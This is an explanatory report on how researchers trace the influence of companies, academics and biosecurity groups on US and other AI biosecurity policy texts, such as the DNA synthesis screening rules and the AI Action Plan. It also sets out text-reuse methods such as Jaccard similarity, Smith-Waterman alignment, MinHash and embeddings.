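# Methods for tracing stakeholder influence on AI biosecurity policy text

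## AI biosecurity policy texts and the records they leave

Methods for tracing stakeholder influence are ways of finding out whose requests changed the wording of a policy. AI biosecurity policies are government rules, guidance and plans meant to stop artificial intelligence from helping anyone make a biological weapon. Companies, academic scientists and biosecurity specialists have all tried to shape what these texts require. Researchers usually try to explain a single provision, meaning one identifiable requirement, recommendation, definition or threshold, such as a rule that DNA sellers must check every order of 50 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) or more.

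Officials worry about both chatbots and more specialised systems. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, explains that a chatbot could help someone gather information and plan an attack. Biological AI models, such as the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold, learn from biological data and help scientists design or simulate molecules. Someone could misuse such a model to design a new toxin, or to alter a known one just enough that a safety check no longer detects it.

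A digital design can cause harm only after someone turns it into physical DNA, so much of the policy concerns the companies that make DNA to order and mail it to researchers. Sellers of custom DNA and RNA check both the order and the customer, a process called nucleic acid synthesis screening. Typically, the seller compares the ordered sequence with a list of "sequences of concern" from dangerous pathogens and toxins, verifies the customer, and reports any order whose problems it cannot resolve. CSET points out that such lists are likely to be incomplete and that a capable buyer can get around them. Benchtop synthesizers, which print DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, leave another gap because no seller sees the sequence.

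### The three groups

The companies are AI developers and DNA sellers. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic care about what governments ask them to test for and withhold, and their trade bodies write to officials too. SIIA, a software industry association, urged one agency to label its recommended practices "aspirational" wherever technical guidance did not yet exist. DNA sellers care about screening. Most already screen voluntarily as members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, and they compete with firms that avoid the expense. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, major US synthesis companies have endorsed legislation that would cover the entire market.

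Academic protein designers and bio-AI researchers build biological AI models and order DNA based on the models' output, so rules on either activity affect them directly. At first it was unclear how much officials would consult them. When the White House commissioned a report on AI and biological risk in 2023, CSET asked whether life scientists outside the weapons field would have any part in it.

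Biosecurity specialists study how to prevent deliberate or accidental biological harm. Most work at think tanks or university centres, such as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit, also has a biosecurity programme. Specialists have long wanted mandatory screening, and according to CSET, a federal advisory board had been recommending it for decades before 2023.

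The groups overlap. EBRC (2025), which sent the government recommendations on screening, is a consortium of engineering-biology researchers with members from industry, academia and government. In June 2026, life scientists, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials signed GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), which called for mandatory screening and record-keeping. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* lists the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic among the signatories.

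### The texts and where they stand

The American sequence begins with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. The order covered AI in general, but one section dealt entirely with biological risk. That section commissioned two risk studies and directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to lead work on a screening framework, with compliance as a condition of federal research money. The order also set a lower computing threshold for mandatory reporting of models trained on biological data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

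By then the order had produced two further texts. One was OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), released on 29 April. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) recounts that federal screening guidance went back to 2010 and had always been voluntary. The framework, however, required anyone spending federal life-science funds to buy synthetic nucleic acids from sellers that screen. Parts of it took effect on 26 April 2025. Nine days later Trump signed Executive Order 14292, on the safety and security of biological research, directing officials to revise or replace the framework.

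The replacement was due in August 2025 but did not appear. A year after the deadline, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* reported that the White House had lost most of its biosecurity staff, while an official there called the Biden-era policy inadequate and said work on strengthening it was under way. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued the new policy, NSTM-6, replacing the 2024 framework. NSTM-6 requires recipients of federal life-science funding to buy only from certified suppliers, who must run every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a verified screening system and keep records for at least eight years. It takes effect in phases and will be fully in force in October 2027. It does not cover privately funded buyers. It may also fail to stop a patient attacker. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), written for a Chinese science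 newspaper, quotes Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who objected that someone could order many shorter pieces from different suppliers and join them.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards, produced the other text that grew out of the 2023 order. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), usually called AI 800-1, is draft voluntary guidance for developers of large general-purpose models that could be used for harm as well as good. A second draft followed in January 2025 with a new appendix on chemical and biological misuse. NIST took comments on it until 15 March, by which time the 2023 order was no longer in force. According to an update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024), the guidance was still an active draft in August 2025.

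In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which listed policies for agencies to pursue and warned that AI could create new ways to make pathogens. Officials were still citing the plan a year later.

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July 2026, contains the most recent research rules. It forbids federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which is roughly work that makes a biological agent more harmful. It replaces a 2024 policy on risky pathogen research and is now being implemented. The provision most relevant to AI exempts purely computational research, including software that designs new biological agents, unless the research involves a foreign "entity of concern". The policy does apply once someone proposes to make a dangerous design in the laboratory. Protein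 designers have obvious reasons to like the exemption, and the methods in this report are meant to help find out whether any of them asked for it and whether asking made a difference.

*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) compares the American rules with parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. The British and EU efforts are useful to compare because their records differ so much. Britain's science and technology department issued screening guidance in October 2024. Like the American guidance of 2010, it is voluntary, and little of its drafting took place in public. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that includes duties on sellers of risky synthetic DNA. As legislation, it must pass through the European Parliament, which publishes amendments with the names of the members who tabled them. Researchers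 can therefore see which politician wanted which words, which they cannot do for any American text on this list.

### Why most of these texts came without a public argument

American agencies leave a detailed record of who asked for what when they use notice-and-comment rulemaking, which the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires for most binding regulations. The agency publishes a proposed rule and invites comments, which normally go into a public docket. It then publishes the final rule with an explanation, in which it must answer the significant comments. An agency that ignores a serious objection risks losing the rule in court. A researcher tracing influence can compare the proposed and final rules, read the comments, and see the agency's official account of why it accepted some requests and refused others. That account can be self-serving, but the researcher can check it against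 the rest of the file.

Almost nothing described above went through that procedure. The president is not an "agency" under the Act, so an executive order needs no draft and no comment period. Guidance like AI 800-1 is not binding, and the Act exempts general statements of policy. The screening framework, its successor and the July 2026 research policy have force through conditions on federal money, and the Act also exempts matters relating to grants and contracts. Because of this last exemption, the government can impose a requirement on nearly every university biology laboratory in the country without having to explain its wording to the people who must follow it.

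Congress could change this for screening. NTI wants a law directing the Commerce Department to write binding rules for all sellers within a year, and such rules would ordinarily have to go through notice and comment.

Agencies often issue a request for information (RFI) instead, a call for public input that does not oblige them to make a rule or reply to the people who write in. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Issues Request for Information* (2024), for example, invited views on chemical and biological AI models until 3 December 2024, and promised only that the input would help the institute develop its approach. OSTP (2023) asked for comments on oversight of risky pathogen research and said they would inform a revised policy. The July 2026 text replaced that revised policy.

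The RFI for the AI Action Plan produced more than 10,000 published responses. Respondents had no draft to react to, so they described what they wanted in the plan, and a researcher cannot compare its wording before and after the responses arrived. NTI's response, by Carter and Teran, in *Public Comment*, also states that the government may reuse its contents without attribution, a statement OSTP had asked respondents to include. Officials could therefore properly copy a sentence from any of the responses without citing the source.

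AI 800-1 has the closest record in this field to a proper rulemaking file, because NIST published drafts and took comments though no law required it to. NIST said in its notice for the second draft that it had made changes in response to the first round of comments, but it did not go through them one by one. The second-round docket number, NIST-2025-0001, appears on the Institute for Security and Technology's *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025). Where researchers can use it, the docket is a better source than the copies that organisations post themselves, which are not always identical to what they sent. For example, Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *NIST AI 800-1 2PD, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) opens with a note that the centre lightly edited it for publication.

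### What a researcher can get hold of

When the public record is thin, researchers can file a freedom-of-information (FOI) request, which is a legal demand for records held by a public body. In the United States, the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) covers NIST, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and OSTP, but not the president's immediate staff or the National Security Council. Their papers fall under the Presidential Records Act, which opens them to requests only five years after a president leaves office, so nobody can request the Biden White House's own files on Executive Order 14110 until January 2030. Emails that White House staff exchanged with an agency can be requested from that agency under FOIA, because it holds its own copy. The agency may still withhold them, since FOI laws exempt many internal deliberations.

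In the table, "none known" means that no public draft, docket or reply has been found, though one may have existed.

| Text | Draft published? | Comments published? | Did the government answer them? | Can FOI law reach the drafters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | No | No | No | Agencies yes; president's staff not before 2030 |
| OSTP screening framework (2024) | None known | None known | None known | Yes, OSTP |
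| NIST AI 800-1 (2024 and 2025) | Yes, two | Yes | Only in general terms | Yes, NIST |
| Executive Order 14292 (2025) | No | No | No | Agencies yes; president's staff not yet |
| AI Action Plan (2025) | No | Yes, responses to the RFI | No | OSTP yes; president's staff not yet |
| Life-sciences research policy (2026) | None known | None known | None known | OSTP and NIH yes; president's staff not yet |
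| NSTM-6 screening policy (2026) | None known | None known, though EBRC posted its own advice | None known | OSTP and NIST yes; president's staff not yet |
| UK screening guidance (2024) | None known | None known | None known | Yes, the department |
| EU Biotech Act (proposed 2025) | Yes, the proposal | Yes | In summary | Yes, through EU rules on access to documents |

People outside the White House may have seen drafts of the texts marked "none known" in the first column. Reason (2025) interviewed Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist who reviewed drafts of the gain-of-function policy while working as a contractor for NIH. The Philadelphia Inquirer found that the small group handling biosecurity at the White House had at times included a part-timer from the research organisation RAND, and that OpenAI had recently held several briefings on biological risk with the White House and half a dozen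 agencies. This kind of access may matter more than a letter to a docket, or not at all, but a study that counted only published comments would miss it.

Researchers use four main methods to study the surviving records. Text-reuse analysis compares published documents to find identical or nearly identical wording in a stakeholder's submission and the policy. Freedom of information (FOI) requests are used to obtain unpublished emails, meeting calendars and internal drafts with margin comments. Elite interviews, conducted with people who took part in a decision or knew it closely, rely on memory and may provide the only record of conversations that nobody wrote down. Process tracing combines these sources. The researcher sets out rival accounts of how a provision came about, works out what evidence each would have left at every step, and searches the documents, released files and interviews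 for it.

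## What it means to influence a provision

A stakeholder has influenced a provision if its actions made the provision different from what it would otherwise have been. The idea goes back at least to the political scientist Robert Dahl, who in 1957 described power as getting someone to do what they would not have done anyway. Dür and De Bièvre (2008), in *The Question of Interest Group Influence*, add that an influential actor brings the outcome closer to what it wants. By their definition, a company whose angry letter provoked officials into tightening a rule would not be influential, even though the letter changed the rule.

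On either definition, claiming influence means comparing the published text with the text officials would have written if the stakeholder had kept quiet. That second text was never written, so researchers cannot consult it. *Policy Influence*, a study of public campaigns aimed at US agencies, quotes the rulemaking scholar Potter, who calls detecting influence "notoriously elusive" for this reason.

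The answer also depends on whether the researcher asks about a single action or an organisation's whole existence. If the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had never sent its March 2025 letter about the AI Action Plan, the plan might well have come out the same. If the centre had never existed, a good deal more might be different, because it has worked on biosecurity for 25 years and runs the website that lists which DNA sellers say they comply with federal screening rules. Both questions are reasonable, but evidence of the centre's long record does not show that the letter mattered.

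### Participation, access and other near relatives

Participation just means taking part, for instance by sending a comment. Thousands of people and organisations answered the request for information on the AI Action Plan, and few of them can have changed the wording. Some may not have been trying to, since groups also lobby to attract new members or satisfy existing ones, as Dür (2008) points out in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*.

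Access means reaching the people who decide, as OpenAI did when it briefed the White House on biological risk. But access may not change policy. Environmental, labour and development groups gained a place in the European Union's trade policymaking, and Dür and De Bièvre examined whether policy changed as a result. They surveyed the groups and studied two cases, one on trade agreements with developing countries and one on access to medicines. The results largely confirmed their expectation that the groups had gained little influence over the outcome.

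Preference attainment means that the final text matches what a stakeholder asked for, whatever the cause. Any protein designer who had asked for the computational exemption in the July 2026 research policy attained a preference when the policy came out, even if no official read the request.

Researchers like preference attainment because they can measure it. Dür describes a method that two political scientists, Schneider and Baltz, applied to 15 European legislative proposals. They measured how far a ministry's first position was from what a group wanted, then subtracted how far the final position was from it. Suppose a biosecurity group wants sellers to screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more. The first draft sets the threshold at 200 and the final rule sets it at 100. The group started 150 nucleotides from its goal and ended 50 away, so it scores 150 − 50 = 100. It would get the same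 score if officials had ignored it and lowered the threshold because screening software had become cheaper.

A group's demands may also differ from what it wants. Dür and De Bièvre note that groups have good reason to exaggerate their demands when they bargain. A DNA seller that wants a threshold of 100 might open by asking for 300. If the policy then set the threshold at 100, a researcher who took the opening request at face value would record a defeat, even though the seller got what it wanted.

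Attributed influence is influence that participants or observers say a stakeholder had. Researchers measure it through surveys and interviews, but the answers can contradict each other. According to Dür, non-governmental organisations complain that business has far more say than they do over European trade policy, while business lobbyists complain about the power of non-governmental organisations. A group may also exaggerate its influence to impress its members, or play it down so that opponents do not organise against it.

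Regulatory capture is a much more serious charge than influence. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), use the term for regulation that an industry deliberately and repeatedly turns away from the public interest and towards its own. Capture therefore requires a pattern of influence that harms the public. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), NIST is responsible for writing the standards and tests for DNA suppliers under the November 2026 screening policy. One supplier persuading NIST to correct a technical mistake would be ordinary influence, but it would be capture if suppliers kept persuading NIST to drop tests that their software failed and dangerous orders got through as a result. Ishan Mehta and Hopkins list capture among the challenges facing screening policy.

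### From a request to a claim of influence

People who credit a group with a provision usually reason like this:

1. The group asked for X.
2. The text contains X.
3. Without the group's request, the text would not contain X.
4. Therefore the group influenced the text.

The conclusion follows if the first three statements are true. Documents can usually show whether the first two are true, provided that X means the same thing in both. If a group asked for "stronger screening" and the government wrote a rule on record-keeping, the request and the rule match only if X is defined very loosely.

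The third premise is the hardest to establish. It applies the definition of influence to the case, and without it the argument shows only that the group got what it asked for. People often leave it out because a request followed by a matching text already looks like cause and effect. Academic researchers have the same problem. *Policy Influence* acknowledges that scholars who study policy mostly have to work with observational data, and that they therefore need some assumption to get from lobbying success (a group got the result it wanted) to influence (the group caused it).

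To defend the third premise, Dür and De Bièvre suggest reasoning about what would have happened without the lobbying. They add that this forces a researcher to be explicit about how the decision was made. In practice, that means saying who decided, what those people already wanted, and who or what else put pressure on them.

Groups choose their requests, so getting what they ask for does not prove that they had influence. A group that asks only for things officials already plan to do will get everything it asks for without influencing the policy. *Policy Influence* found little evidence that public pressure campaigns directly made lobbying coalitions more successful, and suggests that groups may decide whether to campaign based partly on how likely they think they are to succeed. They could decide whether to send ordinary letters in the same way.

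A provision may also have had several causes, each enough to produce it alone, which philosophers call overdetermination. In the usual example, two people throw stones at a window and both stones hit it at the same moment. If either thrower were absent, the window would still break, so the third premise is false of each of them, yet it would be odd to conclude that nobody broke the window. It makes more sense to ask what would have happened without both throwers. Likewise, if ten groups send the same request and officials would have acted on any one of the letters, the groups made the difference together though no single one did, and a researcher can credit their joint demand even without being able to divide the credit among them.

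If a provision was already decided before stakeholders gave their input, removing all of that input would not change the text. The Action Plan's rule on DNA suppliers looks much like this.

### The Action Plan's screening requirement

The biosecurity section of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) recommends requiring every institution that receives federal money for scientific research to use DNA suppliers and synthesis machines with robust screening of sequences and customers. It also calls for ways to enforce this requirement instead of relying on "voluntary attestation", in practice a supplier's own word that it complies.

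Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins centre wrote a commentary on the plan soon afterwards, *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*. Hopkins called the provision one of the centre's main recommendations, so the first two premises seem to hold. But the same passage also explains that the funding and enforcement parts mirror Executive Order 14292 of May 2025, which renewed the funding condition from Executive Order 14110. Hopkins claimed that the recommendation matched the plan, but did not claim that the centre had caused the match.

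The centre's letter matches the provision less well than the commentary suggests. In *Response to AI Action Plan Request for Comment*, Hopkins, Cicero and Inglesby (2025) asked the administration to "preserve and reaffirm" the existing screening framework, extend the compliance deadline by a couple of months, and consider asking those affected what guidance would help. They mentioned that suppliers attested to their own compliance, but their section on screening did not ask the government to change that. Carter and Teran, writing for NTI, asked the government to "bolster" the framework and commit to updating it every two years, but they did not ask for enforcement either.

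| Date | Document | Federal money tied to screened DNA? | Enforcement beyond the supplier's own word? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | Yes | No, suppliers attested to their own compliance |
| March 2025 | Johns Hopkins letter | Asked to keep it | Not requested |
| Early 2025 | NTI letter | Asked to strengthen it | Not requested |
| May 2025 | Executive Order 14292 | Yes | Yes |
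| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Yes | Yes |

The argument fails at its first premise for enforcement, because neither group asked for enforcement in its letter and the obvious source is the May order. Either group may have raised it in a meeting or another submission, but that claim would need evidence.

The funding condition is a better candidate, because both groups asked the government to keep it. But this argument credits two groups with the same result and gives no reason to think that either letter was necessary. Trump's order is a bigger problem for the argument. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026) dates the plan's release to 23 July 2025, eleven weeks after Trump signed the order. Even if nobody had written in about screening, the plan's drafters would have had a recent presidential order with the same requirement in it. They did not have to repeat it in a plan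 about AI, and Hopkins thought it important that they had treated screening as a protection against AI-enabled risks. But Biden's order on AI had already made that connection in 2023.

Another item in the plan shows how easily a recommendation can be linked to the wrong document. Under the plan, OSTP is to bring government and industry together to work out how DNA sellers can share data about suspicious customers, which could help catch someone who splits a dangerous order among several firms. Hopkins called this one of the centre's main recommendations too, but for the updated screening framework. It is not in the screening section of the March letter. To credit the centre, a researcher would need to find the framework recommendation and check that officials received it before they wrote the plan.

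Companies could make the same claim as the centre and NTI. Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, responded to the request for information in March 2025. DNA sellers had supported screening for years through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, and Hopkins, Cicero and Inglesby described that support as enthusiastic. Mehta and Hopkins attribute the policy's momentum to industry support for codified requirements, security concerns in both parties, and a number of biosecurity incidents. If a DNA seller's response also asked for the funding condition, the seller would have as good a claim as the two non-profits. Each additional response asking for the condition makes it less likely that any one response was decisive.

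### Whether the request kept the requirement alive

The fact that the requirement already existed doesn't rule out the centre's influence, because the centre asked officials to keep it. In March 2025 the requirement was at risk. Trump had revoked the order behind it in January, and Hopkins and colleagues reported that people kept asking the centre whether the framework was still in effect. They expected that fewer suppliers were signing up because of this doubt. If nobody had defended the framework, officials might have let it lapse.

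Political scientists use the term "reversion point" for what happens if no new decision is taken. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) used simulations and data on European lobbying to compare several measures of lobbying success, and found that assessments differ depending on whether a measure includes a reversion point. In the centre's case, a plan that reaffirmed the framework was a large gain if the framework would otherwise have lapsed, but gave the centre very little if it would have continued anyway. Dür similarly notes that a group facing organised opponents may fail to move a text in its own direction but still stop them from making it worse.

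Nobody in the spring of 2025 could have been sure that the screening requirement would survive. Specialists disagree even about what the May order did. Hopkins read it as renewing the funding condition, while *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* says it "countermanded" the screening requirements and left their future uncertain. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* also attributes uncertainty about the framework's status to the order. Both readings have some merit, because by telling officials to revise or replace the framework, Trump committed the government to having some screening rules but left everyone unsure about the current ones.

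Still, a possible lapse does not establish the third premise, that someone in government was ready to drop or forget the requirement and the centre's letter changed that. The letter is dated 15 March and Trump signed the order on 5 May, so the letter had only about seven weeks to influence it. The letter also went to officials who were collecting ideas for an AI plan, whereas the order was about the safety of biological research. OSTP had a role in both, so its staff could have passed the letter along, but a researcher would want to see an email or a draft before concluding that they did. A simpler explanation is that the government was already willing to keep the requirement. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, each of the last two administrations had indicated that it was willing to enforce screening standards.

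The evidence therefore supports only the claim that the centre and NTI both attained a preference on the funding condition, and that either may have helped to preserve it. The case for influence would be strong if an early draft of the May order had no screening requirement and an official's later note cited one of the letters.

### Influence that leaves no match

A search for requests that reappear in the final text will miss some influence, because a group may have set the agenda before anyone called for comments. Dür imagines a European directive that interest groups shaped before the European Commission approved the proposal. The groups had nothing left to ask for, so they hardly lobbied as the directive passed, and a researcher who looked only at that stage wrongly concluded that they had no effect.

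DNA sellers began working out how to screen orders about 20 years ago. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* explains that they did so partly to make sure any government requirements would be well reasoned. Their consortium wrote a common protocol for checking both the ordered sequence and the customer. Federal policy now requires both checks, and Carter and Teran describe the 2024 framework as building on the consortium's voluntary commitments. Sellers had little reason to ask for these checks in 2025, so a researcher who counted only that year's letters could miss the industry's largest contribution. However, officials might have thought of both checks without any help.

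Blocking a proposal can leave even less evidence of influence. Dür discusses an oil companies' forum that opposed a European compensation fund for oil pollution. The fund was never created, so there was no provision to search for the companies' wording. According to the original case study, the forum was not particularly influential because it had affected only technical questions. Dür disagreed because the forum had achieved its aims. Researchers who pick their cases from a list of published proposals will miss many such successes, because proposals that lobbyists stop early enough are never published.

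The Congressional Research Service observes that the November 2026 screening policy places compliance duties on DNA suppliers and their customers, and not necessarily on the developers of AI models or biological design tools. The published text would be the same whether AI developers talked officials out of such duties or nobody proposed any for this policy.

Officials can also give way before anyone complains. Dür's example is European farm policy, where the Commission is likely to consider how farm lobbies will react before it proposes a reform. The lobbies may then do very little, because the proposal already suits them. Measures of preference attainment can pick up some of this silent influence, since they record only whether the result suits the group. Dür argues that they tend to overstate influence for the same reason. Process tracing tends to understate it, because researchers can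 mistake a lack of documents for a lack of influence.

DNA sellers might also benefit from anticipation. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* warns that legally requiring all domestic sellers to screen could drive customers to cheaper foreign firms that do not have to, and suggests that a purchasing rule for government-funded research could ease this problem. An official who shared the worry might choose the purchasing rule without hearing from any seller. Whether the sellers influenced that choice depends on where the worry came from. If the official remembered them fighting an earlier proposal, that fight changed the provision. If the official did not want American firms to lose business, the sellers gained from what political scientists call structural power, the weight that business decisions carry with governments whether or not anyone lobbies. Dür counts structural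 power as a channel of influence, but a definition that requires the stakeholder to have done something would exclude it. Only the official's own notes or recollections could show where the worry came from.

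## How text-reuse analysis finds shared wording

Text-reuse analysis searches for shared wording, using many techniques borrowed from plagiarism detection. A researcher studying influence can use it to check whether a group asked for X and the policy contains X, but a match alone doesn't show that the request caused the wording. The method helps most when there is too much to read. Hardly anyone could compare every sentence of the 10,000 responses about the AI Action Plan with every sentence of the plan, but a computer can pick out the few hundred pairs of sentences worth reading.

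### From bills to public comments

Political scientists developed the method on legislation. In *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2015) wanted to know where the contents of the Affordable Care Act, the American health reform of 2010, came from. The Act's formal history was little help, because the Act began as a six-page bill about mortgages for members of the armed forces and the Senate replaced the whole text with 906 pages on health care.

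The three researchers compared the Act with the other bills of that Congress. Of its 432 substantive sections, 312 matched sections of 204 earlier bills, only four of which had become law. One match was a rule that employers must give nursing mothers breaks to express milk, which had appeared in a Senate bill that never got out of committee. The sponsor of an identical House bill separately confirmed the connection, writing on her website that the provision came from her bill. About a quarter of the matching bills had Republican sponsors, although every Republican in Congress opposed the Act.

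Others applied the approach to state bills. DSSG's *Legislative Influence Detector (LID)*, a tool from a data-science fellowship programme, matched a 2015 Wisconsin bill restricting abortion with a 2012 Louisiana bill. The passages were almost identical apart from misspellings and small differences such as "16" for "sixteen". *Text as Policy* (Linder, Desmarais and colleagues, 2018) then compared about 500,000 state bills.

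Wilkerson and colleagues had suggested using the method on public comments too. The political scientist Devin Judge-Lord did so in *Public Pressure*, with 58 million comments on proposed federal rules, but for a different purpose, to find out who had organised them. If thousands of letters contain the same passage, they probably came from one campaign. Judge-Lord counts a comment as part of a mass campaign when it shares a ten-word phrase with at least 99 others. People read a sample to identify the organisation behind each campaign and what it wanted, and a computer then gives the same labels to other letters with the same phrases. Judge-Lord found that just 100 organisations had mobilised more than 80% of the comments.

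This kind of matching compares comments with each other, so it does not show what an agency took from them. It does prevent researchers from treating copies of the same letter as independent comments. Fifty thousand copies contain one request, and counting them separately would greatly exaggerate how many people had thought of the wording.

### The procedure

A study that compares comments with a policy usually has six steps:

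1. Collect the drafts, the comments and the final text, with their dates, and convert them all to plain text.
2. Split the policy into provisions and each comment into claims. A claim is one specific statement about one provision, and a long letter may contain dozens.
3. Line up the draft with the final text and mark every provision that officials changed, added or deleted.
4. Search the comments for wording that matches the changes.
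5. Remove quotations and boilerplate, the standard phrases that turn up in documents of the same type whoever writes them.
6. Have people read the remaining matches next to the original documents.

The third step matters because commenters can copy wording from the draft. Suppose a draft tells DNA sellers to screen orders of 200 nucleotides or more and, in a separate sentence, to keep a record of each customer. The final text lowers the threshold to 50 and leaves the sentence about records unchanged. A trade association's letter that quoted that sentence will match the final text word for word, even though the association contributed nothing. Searching only for the new wording about the threshold removes this false match.

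Wilkerson and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they extended their study from the health reform to all laws of the same Congress. Most laws exist as public bills for months before they pass, and other legislators can copy from them in that time, so the copying behind a match may have gone in the opposite direction from the one the researcher assumes. They concluded that future work should identify the changes made to a bill after its first version and compare only those changes with other bills.

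Most AI biosecurity texts had no public draft, so the third step is often impossible. The best substitute for a draft is the previous policy on the same subject. For the Action Plan's screening requirement, a researcher could set aside wording already in the executive orders of 2023 and May 2025, then search the responses for what remains. This is a weaker test, since officials may have written the remaining words before they read any responses.

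Removing boilerplate takes some judgement. In the health-reform study, boilerplate was the largest category among the matches that people read, and included standard clauses that set up commissions or require reports. Wilkerson and colleagues trained a program to recognise such passages and discarded them. Linder and colleagues instead reduced a match's score according to how closely its wording resembled 1,000 other matches chosen at random, so common phrases still counted, but for less. Technical terms cause a similar problem in biosecurity. Nearly everyone who writes about DNA orders uses "nucleic acid synthesis" and "sequences of concern", so two documents that share those phrases may have nothing else in common.

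### Comparing word sequences

The simplest way to compare two passages is to cut each into short overlapping sequences of words and count how many they share. Imagine that a comment letter contains this ten-word request:

*Suppliers must screen every order of fifty or more nucleotides.*

The final policy contains this provision:

*Suppliers must screen each order of fifty or more nucleotides.*

Each sentence has eight word triples, starting with "suppliers must screen". The Jaccard similarity is the number of triples that appear in both passages divided by the number that appear in either:

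J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|

Changing "every" to "each" alters the three triples that contain that word and leaves five in common. The two sentences have 8 + 8 − 5 = 11 different triples, so the score is 5 ÷ 11, or about 0.45, compared with 1 for identical sentences.

Jaccard similarity works badly when the two documents differ greatly in length. If a 2,000-word letter contained an exact copy of the provision, the two would share 8 triples out of as many as 1,998 and score 0.004. Splitting the letter into claims first avoids this. Another solution is to calculate the share of the provision's triples that occur in the letter, which here is 100%.

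Smith-Waterman alignment, which two scientists devised in 1981 to compare genetic sequences, looks for the best-matching stretch inside two texts and tolerates small differences along the way. The computer draws up a grid with the words of one text down the side and those of the other across the top. It fills in each cell with the score of the best alignment that ends there:

M(i, j) = the largest of
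- 0
- M(i − 1, j − 1) + 3 if word i and word j are the same, or − 2 if they differ
- M(i − 1, j) − 3
- M(i, j − 1) − 3

The second option pairs the two words. The last two skip a word in one of the texts, which lets the alignment continue past an insertion. The zero lets the computer abandon a poor alignment and start again, so a shared passage scores well even if the surrounding pages are completely different. The highest number in the grid is the final score.

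In the example, "suppliers must screen" adds 9 points, pairing "every" with "each" subtracts 2, and the next six words add 18, for a total of 25 out of a possible 30. Linder and colleagues took these point values from the Legislative Influence Detector, whose developers had tested various settings on 165 bills that experts had labelled by hand. They also set a higher penalty for starting a gap than for extending it, because someone who edits a passage often inserts several words at once.

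Now suppose that the officials had rewritten the sentence completely, or had kept the wording and changed the number:

| Final provision, compared with the same request | Shared triples | Jaccard score | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers must screen each order of fifty or more nucleotides | 5 of 11 | 0.45 | 25 |
| Suppliers must screen every order of ninety or more nucleotides | 5 of 11 | 0.45 | 25 |
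| Providers shall check all purchases at least fifty nucleotides long | 0 of 16 | 0 | 3 |

The paraphrase in the last row meets the commenter's whole request, but both scores fall sharply. The two sentences still share only the words "fifty" and "nucleotides", which are too far apart in the request for the alignment to join them. In the middle row, raising the threshold from fifty to ninety would exempt many orders that the commenter wanted screened, yet it lowers the scores by exactly as much as replacing "every" with "each". The scores measure how much wording two sentences share, and a person has to decide whether the differences matter.

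Alignment is also slow. The health-reform researchers had 119,704 bill sections, which make about 7.2 billion pairs, so they first discarded every pair that shared fewer than five sequences of ten words. That left about 1.6 million pairs to align. The filter worked for long sections of legislation, but it would be useless for short recommendations. It would discard even an exact copy of the invented provision, which contains only one ten-word sequence.

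### Near-duplicates and paraphrases

MinHash is a shortcut for finding near-identical documents in a very large collection. A formula turns each word triple into a number that looks random, and the computer keeps only the smallest number from each document. In the first example, the two sentences have 11 different triples between them, and each is equally likely to produce the smallest number. If one of the five shared triples produces it, both sentences keep the same number. The chance of that is 5 ÷ 11, which is the Jaccard score. The computer repeats the process with a few hundred formulas, which gives each document a short list of numbers. It can then estimate the score from how often the numbers in two lists agree, without comparing the full texts.

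*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026), a large dataset of US rulemaking, used MinHash to group form letters. This reduced 10.8 million comments to 7.9 million groups, the largest with about 98,000 near-identical letters about national monuments. MinHash works well when people add a greeting or a postal address to a template. But some campaigns now use software that reorders the sentences and swaps in synonyms, so one campaign looks like thousands of separate writers. Letters rewritten by a language model cause the same problem.

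Researchers use embeddings to find paraphrases. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a language model calculates from a passage, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when the passages are unrelated. An embedding would probably place the paraphrased provision near the original request, because "providers" and "suppliers" occur in similar contexts, and the ninety-nucleotide version nearby as well. Embeddings are good at finding passages on the same subject but much less reliable at detecting a changed number or an added "not", which may be what the commenter and the agency disagreed about.

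A language-model judge can make finer distinctions. The researcher gives a general-purpose model a claim and a provision and asks whether the provision adopts the claim, opposes it or only concerns the same topic. The model can detect when the two give different numbers, such as ninety and fifty. Running it on billions of pairs is too expensive, so researchers usually apply it to candidates that a cheaper technique has found.

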